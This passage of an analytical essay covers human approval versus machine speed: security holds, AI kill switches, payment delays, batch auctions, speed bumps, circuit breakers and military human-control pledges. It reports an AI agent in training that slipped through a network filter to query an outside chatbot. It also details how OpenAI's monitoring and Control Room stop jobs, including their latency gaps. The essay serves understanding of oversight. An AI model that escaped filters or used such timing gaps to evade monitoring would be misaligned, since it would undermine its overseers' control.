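The main objection to holding actions for approval is that anyone who knows what triggers a hold can trigger it on purpose. Login systems have had this problem for decades. If a site locks an account after five wrong passwords, anyone who knows a customer's username can lock that customer out by entering five wrong ones. A rival bidder could use this lockout to delay a competitor in the last minutes of an auction.

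Making the hold narrower removes much of a rival's incentive to provoke it. The site can refuse further attempts from the stranger's device and let the customer continue on one it recognises, instead of locking the whole account. In the payment server example, the agent blocks connections that an intruder would need and leaves the card payments alone. The easier a hold is to provoke, the less harm it should be allowed to do. A hold that anyone can provoke by typing a wrong password should be barely noticeable. A stronger one is reasonable if provoking it requires a working stolen login, because the company will reset the password and the rival will need to steal another login.

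Holds should also end automatically when the user provides better proof of identity, such as a physical security key that a remote intruder is unlikely to have. This is safer than releasing them after a fixed time. If nobody has reviewed a hold after an hour, the agent could narrow it, perhaps by restoring the employee's email but still blocking commands on the payment server. This would let the employee do some work while giving little to an intruder who waited.

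A cap on the number of simultaneous holds limits how much damage a rival can do by provoking them. Suppose the agent may suspend at most three accounts at a time. Nobody can then use it to lock out a whole department, but an intruder could provoke three holds with stolen accounts they don't need and attack with a fourth. The agent should therefore page someone immediately when it reaches the cap. It could also ask to release its least serious hold, or ask for a higher cap for that night.

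Several weaknesses remain. A hold comes too late if the intruder has already copied the data. An intruder who notices the hold learns they have been detected, and may start deleting files through a route the hold doesn't block. An intruder who takes control of the security agent can use its permissions, so the agent's limits must be kept where it can't change them. The procedure also never starts if the agent doesn't notice the intrusion.

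### How long does it take to stop an agent?

There is little independent evidence on how well automatic holds work against real opponents. OpenAI has published figures on how long it took to stop its own AI models in training and testing. The figures are self-reported, but some are unflattering.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a timeout for the company's most serious alerts. The monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Teams that are still unsure therefore take the safer option, but the activity can continue for half an hour first. In the model above, 64% of intruders would reach a second computer in that time. Pausing first and resuming after a false alarm would remove this delay, though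 it would interrupt more harmless work.

The next month, an automatic stop failed, as Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*. On 20 September, an agent in training found a gap in the network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful question, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically, but staff had to end it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. If this alert was one of the most serious, staff took five times as long as the August rule allowed.

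A company that measured only the time to acknowledgement would have recorded a good response that day. The failure also shows why holding actions need regular tests. Two days earlier, California's governor had ordered state officials to advance a kill switch for the most capable AI models and to check regularly that it works.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's safeguards from training to release. One of them is a central system that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng), in *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), describes how it works:

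1. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model in training. Depending on the risk, it raises an alert or pauses the job directly.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identity to Control Room.
3. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't.

The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software stores permissions briefly instead of checking them at every request. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate.

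If staff could have used such a system as soon as they acknowledged the September alert, the agent would have been online for less than 16 minutes instead of about two hours and 40 minutes. Twelve of those 16 minutes passed before the alert, so with such a system in place, detecting the problem faster would save more time than stopping the agent faster.

Thirty-five seconds can still be too long. The fastest intruder in CrowdStrike's data needed less time than that, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have taken about three more actions in those 35 seconds. Stopping a model's output also doesn't necessarily stop a program that the agent has already started on another computer. Stan notes that the problem is harder for models in public use, because they may run in many data centres and their maker may not control all of them.

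If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software defaults to refusing all requests from the jobs it covers until it is working again, so an agent can't escape control by disabling it. But someone could try to disrupt OpenAI's research by attacking this one system. The same default wouldn't suit everyone, because OpenAI can probably tolerate a few hours without training better than a hospital could tolerate losing its computers for that long.

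Automatic monitoring also takes computing power. In August, OpenAI estimated that its monitoring used about 20% as much as the model used to produce the output being checked.

### When a bank delays a payment

*The Payment Services Regulations 2017* normally require British banks to get a payment to the recipient's bank by the end of the next business day, and many payments arrive almost immediately. HM Treasury's *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* let banks take a holding action by delaying a payment for longer if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has tricked the customer into paying.

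Suppose a customer orders a payment on Monday morning, in a week without holidays. The bank has until the end of Tuesday to establish its grounds for suspicion. By then it must usually also tell the customer about the delay, the reasons for it and anything it needs from them. It may delay the payment only to contact the customer or others who can help it decide, for no longer than necessary and no later than the end of Friday.

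Like the procedure above, this rule requires evidence, limits the purpose and length of the hold, and makes the bank explain itself. The FCA, Britain's financial regulator, adds in *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) that the suspicion must have an objective factual basis, so an unusual payment may justify a first look but isn't necessarily suspicious. This requirement should also make it harder for a rival to delay someone's payment, for example by phoning the bank with an invented story about fraud.

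A pause helps the customer in these cases because the bank still has the money. The delay also gives the customer time to talk to someone else. The FCA confirms that the bank may use this time to try to dissuade the customer from paying by another route.

The rule is less clear about what happens if the bank is still suspicious on Friday but has learned nothing new. When several respondents asked about this, the FCA replied that delaying a payment doesn't change the terms on which a bank may refuse it. The bank therefore has to make the payment or find grounds to refuse it under the ordinary rules.

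A mistaken delay can also harm people outside the bank. Payment firms told the FCA that a shop might assume a delayed payment had failed and keep the goods, then receive the money days later. The bank must cover charges and interest that the customer incurs directly, such as a late fee on a credit card, even if it never makes the payment. It doesn't have to compensate a customer who misses a profitable investment. Banks therefore bear only part of the cost of delaying legitimate payments, which gives them some reason to delay too many.

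Payment firms also have a strong reason to stop scams, because since October 2024, the month the delay rule took effect, they have had to reimburse many victims, with the sending and receiving firms sharing the cost. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that the value of these scams over Britain's main fast-payment system was about 21% lower in the following year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The study attributes at least part of the fall to the reimbursement rule. It didn't evaluate the delay rule separately, so it can't show how many scams the delays prevented.

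The evaluation also found that stronger fraud controls had made some payments slower or more awkward, but it found limited evidence of serious wider harm to customers or businesses. Regulators remain concerned about excessive holds. According to the law firm Browne Jacobson's summary of the FCA's 2026 priorities, retail banks should review how they freeze accounts to make sure their controls aren't disproportionate or needlessly harmful.

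### Should the rules be unpredictable?

In its draft guidance, the FCA listed signs that a payment might be fraudulent. It removed the list after banks and others objected that fraud changes quickly and that firms might apply the list too rigidly. A detailed public list would also have shown fraudsters which signs to avoid, so some organisations might prefer to keep their thresholds secret or vary them at random.

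Suppose an agent may make payments of up to £1,000 without asking. A fraudster who knows the limit can keep submitting invoices for £990. If the agent also sends a random one in five of these payments to a person for approval, an average of four will go through before the first check. The chance that ten in a row get through is about 11%, or 35% if the reviewer recognises only half of the fake invoices.

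A daily limit on the total would stop this fraudster more simply, and everyone could understand it. Random checks are more useful when a rival can spread its activity over many accounts, each within its own limit. They help little against someone who needs to succeed only once, because four in five attempts go unchecked.

Random checks are a poor fit for urgent actions. If one in five holding actions had to wait for approval, one in five intruders would have the full 12 minutes. The agent should take these actions immediately, and a colleague can examine a random selection in more depth during the review afterwards. Actions such as erasing a server should still need approval every time.

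Secrecy also makes decisions harder to challenge. A customer whose payment the bank holds may see a friend's identical payment go through, and neither can tell whether the difference came from chance, an error or prejudice. The organisation can reduce this problem by publishing the rule, including the one-in-five probability, and keeping only the individual selections secret until afterwards. It should record how the software made each random choice, so that an auditor can check that the selection was random. Otherwise, staff could claim that any decision they didn't want to explain was a random check.

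## Can the contest be changed so that speed stops paying?

Faster approval and holding actions help a slow party cope with a fast rival. Whoever runs a market can also change its rules so that being slightly faster earns nothing.

### Why competition doesn't remove the prize

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the race for speed in financial markets on continuous trading. Exchanges handle each message as it arrives, so one firm always comes first, even if all the firms see the news at the same instant.

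If ten equally fast firms race over a stale quote and one of them is the market maker trying to cancel it, the market maker loses nine times in ten. If all ten firms buy faster computers, the odds and the prize stay the same. But a firm that doesn't buy them loses every race, so each firm keeps paying for speed.

Budish and colleagues tested this with two investments that track the same index of 500 large American companies, a future traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York. The two prices move almost in step over a minute but hardly move together at all over a millisecond, so a fast trader can buy whichever is briefly cheaper and sell the other. Competition shortened the median price gap from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to seven in 2011, but the median profit from a gap barely changed, at about 0.08 index points, or $4 for each futures contract. One company spent about $300 million on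 a cable that cut the round trip between the two cities from 16 milliseconds to 13.

### Clearing orders together

Budish and colleagues propose frequent batch auctions, in which an exchange collects sealed orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then clears them all at a single price.

Suppose news has just made a share worth £10.03, and a market maker is still offering 1,000 shares at £10.00. Another investor is offering 500 at £10.01. Three firms each want 1,000 shares and bid £10.03, £10.02 and £10.01.

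| Price | Shares offered at this price or less | Shares wanted at this price or more |
|---|---|---|
| £10.00 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| £10.01 | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| £10.02 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| £10.03 | 1,500 | 1,000 |

The exchange sets the price at £10.02, because at £10.01 firms willing to pay more would not get all the shares they wanted, and at £10.03 there would be too few buyers. Whichever bid arrived first, the highest bidder gets 1,000 shares, the next gets the remaining 500, and the third gets none. The market maker loses a penny a share instead of three, and would have lost nothing if its cancellation had arrived at any time before the interval ended.

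Speed still helps when news breaks just before the interval ends. In the London races described earlier, the winner's average lead was 79 millionths of a second. With an interval of a tenth of a second, a lead that small would matter less than once in a thousand times. But that interval is too short to help an agent that has to wait for a person's approval. For a 12-minute approval to matter only one time in a hundred, the exchange would have to clear orders about every 20 hours.

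Longer intervals make investors wait and leave them unsure of the current price. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that short and long intervals both have drawbacks. Several European venues run periodic auctions alongside continuous trading. Major exchanges haven't replaced continuous trading with batch auctions, according to *Minimalist Market Design* (2024). Many of them sell fast data and space for traders' computers beside their own, so they have little reason to end the race for speed.

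Taiwan's stock exchange made the opposite change in March 2020, moving from auctions about every five seconds to continuous trading, The Trade reports. In *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021) found a substantial increase in adverse selection, meaning the losses traders take when they trade with someone faster or better informed. Reductions in other trading costs offset only part of this increase. Trading volume rose, which they think was probably due to latency arbitrage.

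Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) treats the same change as a success, citing more trading, narrower spreads and steadier prices. Citadel Securities is a high-speed market maker, so it has an interest in continuous trading. The change coincided with the start of the pandemic, when trading increased around the world, so the paper uses Hong Kong for comparison. Higher volume alone doesn't show that investors were better off, because the races themselves produce volume.

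Batching may also help less than its supporters hope. In *A Markov model of a limit order book* (2015), fast traders who snap up badly priced orders earn only slightly less in a batch market than in a continuous one. A batch auction removes the reward for arriving a moment earlier, but traders can still profit from spotting a poor price.

### Speed bumps

An exchange can instead keep trading continuously but delay incoming orders, which is called a speed bump. If every message were delayed equally, the fastest firm would still come first. A speed bump protects slower traders only if something useful happens during the delay.

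IEX, an American exchange, delays orders by 350 millionths of a second. Customers can tie their orders to the market price, and IEX's computers update those orders during the delay. The Eleventh Circuit (2026), an American appeals court, explains that the prices are therefore often current before an order meant to exploit outdated prices (latency arbitrage) gets through. The customer doesn't need to be fast, because the exchange applies a rule the customer chose beforehand.

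Some evidence favours such delays. *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019) cites a finding by Hu that spreads narrowed and adverse selection fell after IEX won approval as a national exchange. The betting exchange Betfair delays bets for much longer, because spectators in the stadium see a goal before people watching on television. *Adverse Selection, Speed Bumps and Asset Market Quality* found that longer delays there led to narrower spreads and more bets on offer.

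Exemptions can turn a speed bump, a deliberate delay on trading messages, into another reward for speed. In September 2015 the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha began delaying most messages by a random one to three milliseconds. For a higher fee, firms could post and cancel certain offers without the delay. Large investors usually split an order across several exchanges at once. *The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) found that fast firms saw parts of these orders trade elsewhere and cancelled their offers on Alpha before the rest arrived. Those firms earned over a cent a share more on Alpha than on a similar exchange without a speed bump, while slower firms did worse on Alpha. Spreads on other Canadian exchanges widened. The wider harm is disputed, because there is also some evidence that Canadian trading improved mildly after the change.

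A delay on one exchange can also move the problem to another. In the model in *Order Flow Segmentation, Liquidity and Price Discovery* (Brolley and Cimon, 2018), better-informed traders move from the exchange with the delay to the one without it. Trading conditions improve on the exchange they leave and get worse on the one they join.

Citadel Securities fought IEX's plan to use its speed bump for options, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a fixed price. An option's value depends on the price of the underlying share, so one change in a share's price can make hundreds of option quotes stale. Citadel's lawyer argued that the rule "discriminated in favor of one sophisticated set of market participants", according to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Challenge to IEX Options Venue Draws 11th Cir. Scrutiny* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Loses Challenge to SEC Approval of New Options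 Exchange* (2026) reports that the 11th Circuit upheld the SEC's approval of the plan in May 2026, finding substantial evidence that latency arbitrage harms the options market and that the delay accurately targets it.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

An exchange can also pause trading for everyone at once. One did so for five seconds near the end of the flash crash, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The main official account is the September 2010 *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, written by staff of the CFTC, the American futures regulator, with the SEC.

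| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A fund company's software starts selling 75,000 share-index futures, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:45:27 | The price of the future falls by more than 5% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-speed traders trade over 27,000 contracts, largely with each other, and end up with only about 200 more than they started with |
| 2:45:28 | The futures exchange automatically pauses trading for five seconds |
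| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then recovers |
| By about 3:00 | Most individual shares are back near their earlier prices |

The fund company's software was allowed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. As high-speed traders passed contracts back and forth, volume rose and the software sold faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of similar size, which people had partly handled, took more than five hours. Setting a minimum price would have been a simple safeguard.

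CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, says its pause let more buyers come in. The futures contract reopened slightly higher, at 1,056.75, and reached 1,097 within three minutes. The timing suggests the pause helped, but we can't tell from one event what would have happened without it.

Five seconds is too short for anyone to investigate a crash, but the pause applied to everyone trading the futures contract, so nobody could profit by carrying on while others stopped. In the stock market, many firms paused separately. Their systems automatically stopped trading when prices moved too far, so that staff could check whether the data were wrong and how much risk the firm was carrying. Some firms went back to trading by hand but could keep up with only a few shares. Each firm had good reason to stop, but together they left some shares with almost no buyers. More than 20,000 trades went through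 at prices over 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny or less, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

American authorities later accused Navinder Sarao, a trader working near London, of contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel before anyone could accept them. If the accusation is right, the crash involved deliberate deception of the machines as well as trading too fast for people to keep up.

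### Longer halts and the rush to beat them

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading after a large price movement. American exchanges introduced theirs after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, all trading stops for 15 minutes if the main share index falls 7%, stops again if it falls 13%, and ends for the day if it falls 20%. After the flash crash, regulators added shorter pauses for individual shares. Fifteen minutes is long enough for a person to read the news, call a colleague and change an algorithm's limits.

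An official advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well in 2010 but might be too short after a major news event, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

Traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it starts. If the index is down 6.5% and a halt begins at 7%, an investor who needs cash today has a strong reason to sell immediately, and enough such sales can trigger the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. It is hard to measure because a market that has fallen 6.5% might well have fallen further anyway.

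One example is the rule China introduced in January 2016, which halted trading for 15 minutes when the market moved 5% and closed it for the day at 7%. The market hit both limits on the rule's first day. Three days later, it closed for the day less than half an hour after opening, and regulators suspended the rule that evening. The limits were so close together that anyone still holding shares after the first halt had only minutes to sell before the market closed. American limits are further apart, at 7% and 13%. The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020, and the market did not reach 13% on any of those days. Investors were frightened in both countries, but the Chinese rule gave them much more reason to hurry.

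### Could AI agents wait for all the offers?

A marketplace for AI agents could use a batch auction with a longer interval. A customer's agent would describe what it wants, sellers would submit sealed offers, and the platform would reveal them all together at the deadline. Public tenders have long worked this way. A city might accept bids for a bridge until noon on Friday and then open them together.

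The restaurant owner who takes four minutes to approve each quote would lose nothing if the platform waited five minutes for offers. The offers would have to stay sealed until then, or a fast seller could wait for the last second and undercut the best one by a penny. The platform should also shuffle the offers, because some small models choose whichever is listed first.

The drawback is that every customer has to wait, including those who don't care which restaurant they get. Five minutes is a long wait for a taxi, but two days would be acceptable for choosing a builder. If the interval is too long, customers will go to a platform that answers immediately.

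The experiments described earlier give only indirect evidence. Speed mattered in Microsoft's simulated market and not in Ahmed and colleagues' market of sealed offers, but the two used different models and goods, so the contrast can't show how much the waiting period itself would help. A direct test would give the same agents the same offers with and without the waiting period, then compare how many orders a slow seller wins and how satisfied customers are. A study by Aldrich and López Vargas, cited in *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?*, compared the two systems in financial trading and found better trading conditions with batch auctions.

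CoW Swap, a trading service on Ethereum, already uses batching. It collects orders privately and settles them together, and everyone who swaps the same pair of coins in a batch gets the same price. This gives a trader who watches the public queue much less chance of getting in just ahead of someone like Ann.

### When nobody can set the rules

All of these remedies need an operator who controls the contest. A stock exchange can make everyone wait because it matches the trades, but a company under attack can't make an intruder wait for an auction to close or for an engineer to wake up.

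A company can still build delays into the systems it controls. For example, new administrator accounts could start working an hour after someone creates them, unless a second administrator confirms them sooner. Software would enforce the delay for intruders and staff alike. An intruder could avoid it, though, by stealing an existing administrator's account or finding a flaw in the software.

Rival countries have no common operator either. They can only promise each other to keep people involved.

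### Promises to keep humans deciding

On 20 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Voice of America found no mention of the agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

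Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Its scope is also uncertain, since Udinmwen describes it as covering major military decisions, while Bessent's account has it covering all military decisions. "Involved" could mean that a person approves each strike, watches and can stop it, or chose the target area the day before. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi committed more narrowly to human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put that commitment in writing.

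Britain wants a broader agreement. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to accept that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027 that would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026). Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain needs the United States and China on board.

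### Why such promises are hard to check

An outside observer can't tell whether a drone waited for a person's approval. Inspectors can count missiles and satellites can photograph their launch sites, but a country can switch off an approval step by changing a line of software, then switch it back on before an inspection. Approval records would be better evidence, but a government could forge them, and real ones would reveal how its forces choose targets. A person who approves every strike without reading the request would also satisfy an inspector.

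A weapon's reaction time gives a rival a little information about whether a human approves its shots. If it responds within a tenth of a second, no human approved that particular shot. A slower response doesn't show that a human did, because a machine can be programmed to wait. The rival would also usually learn the reaction time only after the fighting had started.

An example shows what happens to a country that keeps such a promise when its rival doesn't. Suppose winning a clash is worth 10 and losing is worth nothing. If both sides are equally fast, each has an even chance of winning. A side that acts without human approval always beats one that waits for it, but mistakes by the faster side's machines lower that side's result by 2 on average.

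| | Rival keeps its promise | Rival breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Country keeps its promise | 5 | 0 |
| Country breaks its promise | 8 | 3 |

The country gains 3 by breaking its promise, whatever the rival does. The rival has the same incentive, so both break the agreement and end up with 3 each. Both would get 5 if they kept it, but a country that keeps it alone gets nothing.

Penalties can change this if cheating is likely enough to be detected. If the chance of detection is 10%, the penalty has to exceed 30, three times the value of winning, to deter cheating. If better inspections raise the chance to 50%, a penalty of just over 6 is enough.

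The result also depends on how much each side loses from its machines' mistakes. If that loss is more than 5 instead of 2, each side does better by keeping human approval even if its rival drops it, so neither needs a promise from the other. That may be true of nuclear weapons, where one mistake could destroy the country that made it. The promise is hardest to keep where mistakes seem tolerable and a few seconds decide the outcome, as when defending a ship against a swarm of drones.

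Countries may find it easier to agree on measures that give both sides more time. The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, including American missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet targets in roughly ten minutes. Removing them gave Soviet leaders longer to check a warning, without requiring anyone to prove how those leaders made decisions. Inspectors could watch the 2,692 missiles being destroyed. But the treaty still collapsed in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a banned missile, which Russia denied.
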